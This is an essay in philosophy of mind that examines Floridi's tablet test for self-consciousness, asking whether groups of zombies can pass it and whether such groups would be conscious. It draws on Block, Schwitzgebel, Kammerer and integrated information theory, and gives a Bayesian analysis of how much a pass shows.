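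## When such a test is fair

When a critic asks whether a group of zombies can pass the tablet test, Floridi answers that "it should but it does not matter". He thinks a group should be able to pass because a fair test has to allow it, and that this doesn't matter because he never meant to compare you with a group. He uses the word "fair" in three ways.

### Three uses of "fair"

Floridi begins with two games, the fezzes and the boots, that any human, zombie or robot who can reason can win. He says that this guarantees "initial fairness" and avoids begging the question. If the opening game had required consciousness, the experimenter would have assumed a difference between the players instead of finding it.

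Floridi also calls a game fair when all the players have the same information, as in simultaneous play. The tablet test is unfair by this standard, because he has the guard question the prisoners in turn. This puts A, the player he judges the test by, at a disadvantage.

The fairness condition requires that your performance, as a whole conscious agent, could in principle become indistinguishable from that of a system whose parts are all non-conscious. Floridi describes this system as yourself, considered as made of such parts. The condition only rules out tests that fail an agent for being made of non-conscious parts, and it doesn't give any player an advantage over another.

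### The argument for the fairness condition

Floridi states the condition in a single sentence and leaves most of the argument for it unstated. It seems to be this:

1. You can pass the tablet test.
2. You are a system of parts, none of which is conscious.
3. So some system of non-conscious parts can pass the tablet test.

If 2 is true, a test that no system of non-conscious parts could pass is one that no human could pass either. It couldn't show that you are conscious, so the condition is hard to object to.

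The fairness condition is also very easy to meet. A human is a system of non-conscious parts, so one human passing is enough. Floridi goes further and says that zombies "may just be such parts", so we should expect a group of them to do as well as you. But the argument shows only that *some* system of non-conscious parts can pass. Which ones can depends on what the parts do and how they are connected, just as some arrangements of metal parts tell the time and others don't. We know from the counting method, not from the argument about fairness, that the three zombies in the cell pass.

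### Who would deny that your parts are not conscious

Panpsychists disagree with Floridi's remark that everybody should accept that the parts are not conscious. They hold that the basic constituents of matter have some very simple kind of experience, so if you divide a person into particles, every part is conscious. They could still accept a version of the argument, because hardly any of them think that an electron knows who it is. If we replace premise 2 with the claim that none of your parts could pass the test alone, we can still conclude that a system can pass when none of its parts can.

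The answer also depends on how you are divided into parts. Cutter argues in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* that if physicalism is true, certain parts of your body are also conscious, with experiences similar to yours. These parts might include your brain, your head, or all of your brain except one neuron. Cutter thinks this counts against physicalism, since there is only one conscious being where you are. A physicalist who accepts the extra conscious beings can still defend 2 by choosing smaller parts. The argument needs only one complete division of you in which no part is conscious, such as a division into single cells or atoms.

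Substance dualists reject 2 for a different reason. They hold that you are a non-physical mind, or have one as your essential part, so the parts of your body are not parts of whatever is conscious. Barnett reaches a similar view in *You are Simple* by considering pairs of people. If you and he each pinch an arm, each of you feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. He considers whether this is because a pair has too few parts, has parts of the wrong kind or in the wrong relations, or is a mere collection and not a structure. He argues that even together these explanations are not enough, because billions of people organised like a brain seem to him no more able to taste blueberries than two people are. He concludes that a pair cannot be conscious because it has parts at all, and that every conscious being is simple.

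If Barnett is right, you are not a system, and a test that every system failed could still be fair to you. But his argument relies on our finding it absurd that a composite thing could be conscious, and he doesn't expect it to persuade a confident materialist. Most people who discuss zombies and robots in Floridi's terms would accept 2, at least for neurons.

### From neurons to zombies

Barnett adapts an example from Peter Unger and Arnold Zuboff that helps to show whether an argument about neurons also applies to whole zombies. Surgeons separate your brain into single neurons and put each in its own container, miles from the others. Radio transceivers carry the signals between them, so your body behaves as it always did. Barnett adds a human understudy for each neuron, who has learnt to send the same signals. On Mondays the understudies operate the transceivers in place of the neurons.

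Barnett uses the story to ask whether the scattered system is conscious, but the fairness argument depends only on the system's behaviour. Zombie understudies could learn a neuron's routine as well as anyone. If the guard gave your body an innocuous tablet on a Monday, your body would say "Heaven knows" and then correct itself, just as it would have done on a Sunday. So the argument also applies to zombies who take over the work of the neurons one by one and keep the neurons' connections.

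It doesn't carry over to three zombies in a cell. They are connected only by what they see and hear of one another, and none of them does the work of any part of your brain. The Monday zombies reproduce what happens in your head when you recognise your own voice, whereas the three in the cell avoid having to recognise a voice. Each of the three has far more ability than a neuron, but this doesn't make up for the missing organisation, because if it did, a single zombie would already do better than a brain.

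### One agent against three

You and the group both win in two steps, but when play is simultaneous, the group needs six utterances and you need only two. The group also has three throats, three pairs of ears and three tablets.

The zombies' extra voices matter most, because each one is evidence about a tablet. But the zombies have to identify three tablets and you only have to identify one, so you have as much evidence per tablet as they do. Their advantage is that they only have to find out whether everybody can speak, while you have to find out whether *you* can.

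We can compare three zombies with three humans so that the numbers are equal. In simultaneous play, the guard hears "Heaven knows" three times from each cell and then "innocuous" three times, so he can't tell which cell holds the humans. In sequential play, if the prisoners are human, A corrects himself before the guard turns to B, and B corrects himself before the guard turns to C. Zombies who rely on counting don't correct themselves until they have heard the third voice. So when both sides have the same resources, the test separates them only in sequential play, and only by what happens before C speaks.

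### Three claims in conflict

Floridi makes three claims about the tablet test:

- Only conscious agents can pass it.
- A group of non-conscious agents can pass it.
- That group is not conscious.

If a group counts as an agent, these claims cannot all be true, because a non-conscious group that passes the test is an agent that passes without being conscious.

Denying that a group is an agent doesn't remove the conflict, because Floridi also says that C, a single zombie, will correct its statement and pass when it hears the third voice. C had help from the other two, but so did C in the fez game, and nobody doubts that C won.

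Alternatively, Floridi could deny that the group passes. His 2010 reply to Bringsjord requires an agent to pass regularly. This would exclude zombies who only count voices, because they do badly when the guard deals the tablets at random, but it wouldn't exclude zombies who each answer for the neighbour on their left.

Floridi maintains that the group can pass and that it is not conscious, and he limits what he infers from a pass.

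### The restriction to player A

Floridi compares you only with a single zombie, both of you in A's position. A answers before anybody else has spoken, so he lacks the information that C will have. You can pass from this position and, according to Floridi, a zombie cannot. The claim that only conscious agents pass then means that whoever answers first, and works out his state before the guard turns to B, is conscious. This claim isn't contradicted if C passes later or if all three zombies pass together.

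A critic could respond by putting the whole group in A's position. Floridi answers that the group would then be a single agent, and would have to coordinate its answers with two more groups in the positions of B and C. If there are three zombies in each position, the members of the first group have heard three voices once they have answered, and as far as they can tell from counting, up to six players may be mute. Adding members doesn't help, because as long as the three groups are the same size, the first group has heard only a third of the voices when its turn ends.

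It makes sense to concentrate on A because he is the only player who cannot have used the others' answers. Floridi's games differ in where the player gets his information, and the tablet test is about what a player can learn from his own answer. Other players' answers interfere with this. Restricting the test to A also gives the human and the zombie the same information, which is what Floridi means by fairness between players.

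But he gives a slightly different reason. He says he compared you with a single zombie "precisely because" you and a group would both be able to win. That explains why he needs the restriction but doesn't justify it. The restriction also fits badly with the end of his paper, where he says that Dretske overlooked what an agent can infer by interacting with other agents, and gives the tablet test as his example. Once we look only at A, the guard is the only other agent involved.

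The roles of B and C are also odd. A human in A's position makes no use of them, so it shouldn't matter if the guard sends them away. But a zombie that knows the game has only one player can then pass by counting. It hears one voice and concludes that the only player isn't mute. As in the group, it can answer correctly without knowing that it is the player, and it can't think that the guard's question was meant for anyone else.

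A zombie tested alone could therefore pass by counting, and only the presence of two silent companions prevents this. Floridi's definition of the knowledge game rules out the one-player version because it requires at least two interacting agents, but he doesn't connect this requirement with the zombies. If the tablet test detected self-consciousness directly, removing the other prisoners would not make it easier for zombies to pass.

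### A group in A's position

Floridi assumes that a group in A's position could only count voices. Its members could also watch one another. Suppose the guard treats two zombies as one player and puts them in A's position. One of them, the speaker, takes the tablet and answers for both, while the other watches:

1. The guard asks which tablet the player took, and the speaker says "Heaven knows".
2. The watcher sees the speaker's lips move and hears the words.
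3. It infers that the speaker is not mute, so the tablet was innocuous.
4. It whispers to the speaker to say "innocuous", and the speaker does.

The guard hears two answers from A's position before B or C speaks, just as he would from you. Neither zombie recognised its own voice, since the watcher recognised someone else's, which Floridi's zombies can do, and the speaker followed an instruction, which is no harder for it than answering the guard. The pair doesn't need to coordinate with any other groups.

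The whisper doesn't break Floridi's rule against inner perception and self-testing, because the watcher relies only on a public event, which the guard also saw and heard. Floridi can exclude the pair only if he can show that it is two agents, since one would then have helped the other and the guard could disqualify them for cheating. If the pair is one agent, the whisper is a signal between its parts, like those that pass between regions of your brain when you hear yourself speak and draw a conclusion.

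The body run by zombie understudies on Mondays is a harder case for Floridi. It has one mouth, takes one tablet, sits in A's position and passes without any whispering in the cell, so restricting the test to A doesn't exclude it. Floridi would have to say either that this system is conscious, although it consists of zombies doing the work of neurons, or that something that isn't conscious can pass as A.

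### Where one agent ends

Floridi decides what counts as one agent by choosing a level of abstraction, that is, which features of a system to observe. His black box of three computers is one agent to an observer outside it and three to an observer who opens it. Neither description is wrong, and an engineer can use whichever suits the job. But the guard presumably can't change whether a group is conscious by deciding whether to look inside the box, so a test for consciousness needs a boundary around the agent that doesn't depend on the observer's choice.

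One candidate is physical connection. *Consciousness and Topology* (Mills 2020) discusses Rory Madden's proposal that our ordinary idea of a conscious subject requires something topologically integrated, roughly a thing in one piece. This gives Floridi the boundaries he wants in the cell, where you are one subject but neither the pair of zombies nor the group of three is. It would also exclude the Monday system, because its zombies are miles apart. But it seems to exclude your neurons on Tuesday too, when they are working again but still in separate containers, even though your body behaves as it did before the surgery. And if the zombies were small enough to fit inside a skull and touched one another, this criterion would no longer exclude them for being scattered.

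Hilary Putnam proposed a different kind of rule in 1967. As Barnett reports, Putnam held that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. Under this rule, three human prisoners can't make up one being that feels pain. But the rule doesn't exclude a group of three zombies, which is the case of concern, because none of them feels anything.

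The guard could also count whatever receives one tablet, one question and one verdict in the game as one agent. This rule is clear and doesn't require him to look inside anything, so it suits a behavioural test. Under this rule, the speaker and the watcher count as one agent, and they pass.

The restriction to A is therefore a reasonable way to isolate one source of information, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the three claims. It rules out C and three zombies who each play for themselves, but not a group that plays as A. The conflict can instead be resolved either by accepting that any group that passes is conscious, or by treating a pass as evidence of consciousness rather than proof, so that one non-conscious winner no longer refutes the test.

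### Conscious agents who fail

A test can also be unfair to conscious beings that it fails or leaves out. Floridi points out that a game of talk and logic excludes infants, chimpanzees, orang-utans and bottlenose dolphins, although they consistently pass the mirror test. This is awkward for a test of self-consciousness, because a chimpanzee that sees a mark in the mirror and touches its own head seems to have connected what it sees with itself, much as the prisoner connects a voice with himself. The chimpanzee may be excluded only because it can't follow a conversation about tablets.

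Some people who cannot take the test as Floridi describes it could take another version. A muting tablet would make no difference to someone who already cannot speak, but a person who uses sign language could play with Floridi's arm-paralysing tablets. The guard has to choose a means of communication that the player has, that a drug could take away, and that the player can notice using. A deaf person who speaks could tell from the guard's reaction, rather than the sound, that they had spoken. But someone who is conscious and completely paralysed has no means of communication for a drug to take away.

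Changing the means of communication doesn't help people who cannot follow the puzzle. A small child, a person with dementia or an adult who is bad at riddles may say "I don't know" and stop there. Any of them could be well aware of having spoken and still not see what that has to do with the tablet.

Floridi's general reply is that failing the test proves nothing, because passing is only a sufficient condition. He adds that he is asking how *you* know you are not a zombie, where "you" are a grown-up who can understand the question. Dretske limits the question in the same way, because he thinks infants and animals don't know that they are conscious. Excluding them therefore doesn't weaken the test as long as it is only an answer to Dretske.

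But Floridi also offers the knowledge game as a way to tell conscious agents from non-conscious ones, and anyone who uses it that way has to interpret the failures. In his thought experiment, he stipulates that zombies match humans in perception, language and reasoning, so only the difference in consciousness can explain why a zombie fails where a human passes. This may be why he writes that the agents who fail lack self-consciousness, even though he treats passing as sufficient but not necessary. With real subjects, nobody can stipulate that all their other abilities are equal.

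Saying that failure proves nothing doesn't mean that it is never evidence. Suppose Floridi is right that only conscious agents pass. Let *c* be the probability, before the test, that a subject is conscious, and let *p* be the probability that it would pass if it were. If the subject fails, the probability that it is conscious becomes

(1 − *p*)*c* / (1 − *pc*).

How far a failure lowers the probability that a subject is conscious depends on how likely a conscious subject of its kind would be to pass. Suppose *c* is 50 per cent. If such a subject would pass nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If it would pass one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent. For an infant, *p* is zero, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

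The early games could help here, although Floridi doesn't suggest this use. A subject that wins the fez game understands the rules and can eliminate cases. If it also wins the drink game, it can hear a question and reason back to what made hearing it possible. If it then fails the tablet test several times, we can't easily blame its hearing, its language or its logic. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence than the same failure by a subject that had lost every game.

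We still have to estimate *p*, and we can do so only from subjects we already take to be conscious, who are mostly human adults. We have no comparable figure for conscious dolphins or conscious machines. Patients who don't respond to anything would fail the tablet test whether they were conscious but unable to move or not conscious at all.

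## Whether the group that passes is itself conscious

Floridi grants that three zombies can pass the tablet test, but adds that this "does not mean that the multiagent zombie system is conscious". Strictly, he says only that we can't infer from the pass that the group is conscious. The group might still be conscious, which would remove the conflict between his three claims. But he also calls its performance "close-to-conscious", so he evidently thinks the group is not conscious, and he needs a reason for thinking so.

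He can't argue that the group lacks experience just because its members do. His fairness condition starts from the premise that you are conscious and none of your parts is. If neurons that feel nothing can make up a person who feels, three zombies might make up a group that feels. Whether they do must depend on how they work together. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, using an example in which the parts are people.

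### A nation in place of a brain

The example comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). His simplest target is the view that having a mind consists in following the right machine table. A machine table lists what a system does and which state it goes into next, for each state it can be in and each input it can receive. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for a dime and also takes nickels, worth half as much. In its first state, it gives a Coke for a dime, but for a nickel it gives nothing and goes into its second state. In the second state, it gives a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state. Anything that works like this follows the table, whatever it is made of. Functionalists don't think this machine has desires, but on this simple version of functionalism, pain is a state in a table of the same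 kind, only vastly longer.

Block then imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one line of your table. For example, when the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and replaces the card with one that shows M. In a version that Block thinks is more likely to be physically possible, a billion people in China do the men's work for an hour. Radios link them to one another and to the body, and satellites display the current state.

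If being in pain is just being in the right state of the table, this system can be in pain. Block doubts that the system experiences anything. If it doesn't, pain must be more than a state in a table. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, "qualia" being the felt qualities of experience.

One objection is that the nation would be far too slow to hold a conversation. Block answers that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse films, and their slowness would be no reason to deny that they have minds. Another objection, according to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), came from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that an adequate copy of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 little men. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so our sense that it would feel nothing may be weak evidence.

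Block also admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely than a crowd to feel anything. But we know that brains can support experience, because we have brains and experiences ourselves, and we don't know this about crowds. He adds that if the nation's body screams, the best explanation is that somebody designed it to imitate our screams.

A functionalist can accept that the nation is conscious or change the theory. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* says that if the nation lacks mental states like ours, functionalism of just about any variety is false. One possible change, which *China brain* attributes to Piccinini, ties mental states to the particular mechanisms that brains use. A nation that passes radio messages wouldn't automatically have those mechanisms.

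### How the three zombies differ from the nation

In Block's example, each citizen does something simple, but together they have a whole person's organisation, whereas each of the three zombies in the guard's cell has nearly that organisation, and what they do together is simple.

The group's table for the simultaneous test is only a few lines long. In its first state, the group answers the guard's question by saying "Heaven knows" in all its voices. If it hears three voices, it goes into its second state, where it says "innocuous". This table is no more complicated than the Coke machine's. A much longer table could describe everything the three zombies might do in any situation, but most of it would describe what each zombie can do by itself.

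So a functionalist has no reason to think that the three together are conscious. The individual members are more of a problem for Floridi, because he allows that a zombie in the crushing boots has a state that does the same job as your pain. In Block's toy example of a functionalist theory, pain is a state that is caused by skin damage and makes one say "ouch" and worry, and the worry wrinkles one's brow. A zombie could have all of this, if "worry" is also defined by its causes and effects. Functionalists would use a much richer theory, but if a zombie's state fits that theory too, they will say that the zombie is in pain.

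If functionalism is true, a full functional duplicate of you must therefore have experience. Floridi's zombie isn't quite a duplicate. It can't recognise itself as the speaker, so a functionalist could agree that it lacks self-consciousness, but she would still need a reason to think it lacks experience altogether.

A functionalist would also reach a different verdict if zombies did the work of your neurons, as in Barnett's example of the human understudies. That system would have your organisation and would differ from Block's nation mainly in having zombies for citizens, so she should call it conscious. Functionalism can therefore support Floridi's view of the three in the cell, but not of every system of zombies.

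### Large groups and small ones

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should expect some groups to be conscious even if nobody designed them to copy a brain. He imagines aliens that resemble woolly mammoths and talk, joke and vote much as we do, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. He thinks materialists should accept that these aliens are conscious, because refusing would be prejudice in favour of our own biology. Materialists who accept this can't rule out a group just because it consists of separate animals, and if they also think that rabbits are conscious, they can't require much intelligence. Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States meets the remaining requirements at least as well as a rabbit does, because it exchanges information on a huge scale, responds flexibly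 to threats and opportunities, and monitors itself.

He supports the claim about scale with a rough calculation. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1/300 of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections.

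By the same calculation, three zombies who watched one another would have about 10⁶ connections, a hundred million times fewer. The tablet test doesn't require even that many, since each zombie only has to hear three voices. Schwitzgebel mentions the Census Bureau as part of the country's self-monitoring, and the group of zombies similarly monitors itself a little by counting its three voices, but a turnstile that counts visitors does as much.

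David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a group may not be conscious if its abilities come mostly from its members' abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. This objection fits the cell better than it fits the United States. Schwitzgebel illustrates it with a mammoth run by two little people who talk to each other in its hump, and he grants that one might plausibly deny that the mammoth as a whole is conscious. He replies that the United States is different because its hundreds of millions of members exchange enormous amounts of information. He also points out that much of the work in a human mind may happen inside subsystems that then share their results.

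Three zombies who exchange a few words are much closer to the two in the hump than to a nation, so Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't support the idea that the group in the cell is conscious. It does support the idea that the group's members are conscious, because they act and speak much as we do, and he thinks a materialist should accept such behaviour as a good reason to call even strange aliens conscious.

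A materialist can deny that nations are conscious by holding that consciousness requires neurons packed together in a brain, or something biologically similar. Schwitzgebel calls this view neurochauvinism and thinks examples like Block's give it intuitive support. It also wouldn't help Floridi treat the group's members as non-conscious. He describes his zombies as biological agents almost like us, and if they have brains like ours, they are conscious on this view. Only the group would lack consciousness, because its three brains communicate by voice.

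### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Other philosophers exclude groups with a rule about parts and wholes, such as Putnam's from 1967. As Barnett and Schwitzgebel word it, the rule applies only to wholes whose parts can feel pain, so it doesn't cover the three zombies. But in the text that Block quotes, the parts must not "separately possess Descriptions", meaning they must not have the kind of organisation Putnam identified with the capacity for pain. Zombies with a person's organisation have it, so on this wording the group can't feel pain.

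Putnam was a functionalist who held that anything with the right organisation can feel pain, so the two wordings should mean the same thing to him. They differ in meaning only for someone who believes in philosophical zombies.

Block finds it hard to state the rule so that it excludes the right cases. If it applies only when *all* the parts have minds, it fails to exclude his robot, whose mechanical body has no mind. If it applies when *any* part has a mind, it implies that pregnant women feel no pain. He therefore tries a version that applies when a part has the same kind of organisation as the whole and plays a crucial role in giving the whole that organisation. Even the weakest version excludes the three zombies, since the group can be divided into three zombies with nothing left over.

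Block rejects the last version too. He imagines people smaller than our elementary particles who fly spaceships so that the ships behave exactly like electrons and protons. You move to their part of the universe, eat and breathe matter made of these ships, and after a few years your body consists mostly of them. Your synapses work as before, so Block thinks you would still feel pain. He concludes that whether the whole is conscious depends on how the minds of its parts contribute to the way it works.

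Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also excludes the group, but by comparing it with its members. As Schwitzgebel describes the theory, any system that integrates information is conscious, even a light sensor that integrates a single bit. But when one such system lies inside another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious, a rule Tononi calls the exclusion postulate. He defends it by Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more things than necessary, and by the apparent absurdity of a group consciousness arising from two people talking.

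That example closely resembles the guard's cell. If the zombies have brains like ours, each brain presumably integrates far more information than their short exchange does, so the theory implies that each zombie is conscious and the group is not. But if the zombies' heads somehow integrated almost nothing, the group might integrate more than any of its members, and the theory would imply that the group is conscious.

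Schwitzgebel objects that, under the theory, people's consciousness could depend on an election. If a country held a vote with enough ballot measures, organised in the right way, the country might integrate more information than any voter's brain. All the voters would then lose consciousness, perhaps because of one additional postal ballot, but would still talk and act as before. He also asks why a group can't have a little consciousness if the theory implies that a light sensor does.

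A narrower rule comes from Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*. He accepts that the right organisation normally makes a system conscious, but makes an exception when two conditions hold:

- Some part of the system does a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
- If no part did a job of that kind, the system would lose the organisation that would normally make it conscious.

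The United States meets both conditions because it depends on citizens who think about the United States. The insect-headed mammoths do not meet them, because no insect has any idea of the mammoth. You would not meet them either if tiny conscious organisms took over the work of some of your neurons, because ordinary neurons can do the same work without thinking about you.

This rule doesn't exclude the three zombies. They think about the whole group when they reason that three players have spoken, but on Floridi's account they do so without consciousness. Even if they were conscious, the task wouldn't require consciousness, because three buzzers and a lamp can do it. The rule is no reason to call the group conscious either, because it only excludes systems that would otherwise be conscious. The group would first need an organisation that is normally enough for consciousness, and counting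 three voices is hardly enough.

In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel asks what it means for a job to "require" conscious thoughts. He imagines Leo, who manages video feeds from an ocean trench for a conscious group. Leo learns that the group exists and keeps working as before. One day he is depressed and carries on only because he thinks of what the group would lose if he stopped. His thought about the group is now required in one sense. The group might therefore stop being visually conscious of that part of the trench until Leo cheers up, even though it still processes the pictures in the same way.

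If "required" instead means that nothing without consciousness could do the job, Schwitzgebel thinks the first condition may be impossible to meet. He imagines replacing the population of the United States with non-conscious people who behave the same way, which Kammerer's own theory seems to allow. Floridi's zombies raise the same problem, because if they can do almost everything a conscious person does, very few jobs in a group require a conscious member.

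Kammerer defends his rule by appealing to simplicity: we shouldn't call something conscious if other subjects' mental states already explain what it does, which is why nobody thinks a puppet is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that cells might explain everything a human does, and that group-level explanations are sometimes simpler. For example, an army lands at a certain place because it has the clearest path to the capital, and explaining the landing through every private's motives would take much longer. The zombies' behaviour has a short explanation at either level, since each heard three voices and drew the conclusion. So in their case, simplicity gives no reason to add a group mind.

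### What the verdicts depend on

The table applies each view to Floridi's zombies, assuming that they have brains like ours and behave like us except in the ways he describes.

| View | Each zombie | The three together |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | probably has experiences, but may lack self-consciousness | not conscious, because their joint organisation is too simple |
| Functionalism with Putnam's clause | the same | cannot feel pain |
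| Integrated information theory | conscious | not conscious |
| Materialism that accepts conscious nations | probably conscious | no reason to think so |
| Functionalism with Kammerer's exception | probably has experiences | the exception doesn't apply, but their joint organisation is still too simple |
| Neurochauvinism | conscious | not conscious |

None of these views gives Floridi a reason to think that the group is conscious, and several rule it out. But if any of them is right, the three members he describes probably have experiences and are bad at recognising their own voices, so their success doesn't show that agents without experience can pass.

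Someone who still believes in Floridi's zombies can argue for his conclusion in another way. If a being can have a person's perception, language and reasoning and still feel nothing, then that organisation is not enough for experience. Three such beings exchanging a few words add very little organisation, and it would be surprising if that small addition produced experience.

This argument works well for zombies who count voices, but it is weaker for the speaker and the watcher who together play as A. As a pair, they can notice that the player has spoken and correct the answer, which neither can do alone. Floridi thinks this ability is what separates a self-conscious agent from a zombie. He could reply that neither member recognises the pair as itself, since he describes consciousness as a state in which "the agent and the I merge". But a person can be self-conscious even though none of their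 neurons recognises the person as itself.

None of the verdicts in the table depends on the group having passed. Suppose the guard gives one of the three a muting tablet, so that zombies who can only count voices fail. Every entry stays the same, because the zombies' brains, their number and the way they communicate are unchanged. We can learn little about these things from a pass. As Block explains, a system's organisation includes what it would have done in other states or given other inputs, and a pass shows only what it did in one case.

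Floridi is therefore entitled to say that the group's success doesn't make it conscious. To say that the group isn't conscious, he has to use information he has because he invented the example, such as how many zombies there are and how each reached its answer. The guard's record of the answers doesn't include this information.

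## How much a pass says about consciousness

A guard who has only the record of answers can still treat a pass as evidence of consciousness. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often conscious candidates pass than non-conscious ones, and if both pass equally often, a pass is no evidence either way.

### A worked example

As before, *c* is the prior probability that a candidate is conscious and *p* its chance of passing if it is. Let *q* be its chance of passing if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a candidate who passes is conscious is

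*pc* / (*pc* + *q*(1 − *c*)).

Floridi's claim that only conscious agents pass amounts to setting *q* at zero. The probability is then 1, whatever the other numbers are.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9. Suppose also that an ordinary non-conscious candidate answering alone passes one time in twenty, while a coordinated group or a machine built for the test passes nine times in ten. Then *q* depends on what share of the non-conscious candidates are coordinated groups or machines built for the test.

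| Share of non-conscious candidates that are coordinated or purpose-built | *q* | Probability that a candidate who passes is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 95% |
| one in ten | 0.14 | 87% |
| one in four | 0.26 | 77% |
| half | 0.48 | 65% |
| all | 0.90 | 50% |

The conscious candidates pass at the same rate in every row. A pass becomes weaker evidence only because more of the non-conscious candidates can pass too, and in the bottom row it gives the guard no more reason to think a candidate is conscious than he had before the test. The Nao robots passed with a program written for the purpose, so a guard who tests machines can't assume that the top row applies.

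Repeating the test helps only a little. Suppose one in ten of the non-conscious candidates is coordinated or purpose-built, and each candidate's chance of passing is the same every time. A second pass raises the probability that a candidate is conscious from 87 to about 91 per cent, because it eliminates candidates who passed the first time by luck. Further passes leave the probability at about 91 per cent, because the coordinated and purpose-built candidates pass as often as the conscious ones.

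The guard should also use whatever he knows about the particular candidate. If he hears three voices behind the door, he should use the bottom row, even if such groups are rare.

### A machine that looks up every answer

A system could perform flawlessly without thinking, as Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines an hour-long Turing test. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

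The machine stores the list of conversations. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The tester replies, and the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

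He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he can play chess.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that we can tell the machine isn't intelligent from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. A more common objection is that nobody could build it. Block estimates that an hour's test would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

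Palminteri and Wu, two cognitive scientists, are not satisfied with that reply. In *A Cognitive Scientist's guide to Machine Consciousness*, they say that science deals with physical possibilities, and that a tester who had to wait forever for an answer could reject the machine on its behaviour alone. They describe the machine's memory as infinite, which isn't quite right, but a finite list of that length is just as impossible to build.

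The tablet test doesn't have this protection. A winning performance is two short answers to one question, so a player could store it on a scrap of paper. A list of prepared answers becomes unmanageable only if the guard varies what he says. If he makes ten remarks and chooses each from a thousand possibilities, the list has to cover 10³⁰ sequences.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument applies to consciousness if searching a list involves no experience. It doesn't apply directly to the three zombies, because they hear voices and draw a conclusion themselves rather than repeating somebody else's. Block also warns against rejecting a system just because it works differently from us. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals but had quite different psychological mechanisms. So anyone who objects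 that the zombies reach the answer by another route also has to say what that route lacks, which is any step where a player recognises its own voice.

### Networks with the same behaviour and different wiring

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, start from a mathematical result about neural networks. In a feedforward network, signals travel from input to output and never loop back. In a recurrent network some of them do, as in the brain. Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory both imply that recurrent networks are conscious and feedforward networks are not. Doerig and colleagues call them causal structure theories, because they tie consciousness to how the parts of a system act on one another. Their argument against such theories has four premises:

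1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that ultimately depend on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent network, some feedforward network has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their inner workings.
4. Scientists can't assume at the outset that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

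A defender of a causal structure theory can then either accept that the feedforward copy of a conscious system is conscious, which makes her theory false, or deny it, which no experiment will ever support.

Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals. The patient still says she hears the rain and enjoys it, and she does as well as before in every hearing experiment. According to a causal structure theory, her experience of sound has changed or disappeared, although neither she nor anyone else can report a difference.

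Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which is zero in a feedforward network. An engineer could also raise a network's Φ as high as they liked without changing its behaviour, by inserting a recurrent device with a high Φ and then adding a stage that cancels the device's effect on the signals. With the right device, the theory would imply that the network was having a different experience from the one it reported, such as smelling ham when it reported seeing a cat.

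Doerig and colleagues admit that feedforward copies of recurrent networks usually need far more neurons. They suggest that brains have loops because a skull has limited room for neurons. This would explain why measures based on Φ track wakefulness in people even if consciousness doesn't consist in Φ.

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the problem in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). An experimenter infers what a subject experiences from one set of data, usually reports, while a theory predicts it from another, such as the wiring of the brain. In what Kleiner and Hoel call a substitution, the system is changed so that the reports stay the same but the theory makes an incompatible prediction. The experimenter draws the same inference in both cases, and incompatible predictions can't both match it, so the theory is wrong about at least one of them. A theorist could avoid this by basing the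 predictions on the reports themselves, but then the predictions and the inferences could never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that systems can behave identically but differ in consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that count coins in the same way but have different inner structures. Under the theory, two of them are conscious to different degrees, and the third, which is feedforward, is not conscious.

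Another reply, described in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), is that healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, whereas a substituted system could not. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that integrated information theory makes experience irrelevant to what we report, so it gives us no reason to trust even our own reports. They think the theory undermines itself, because it takes such reports as its starting point.

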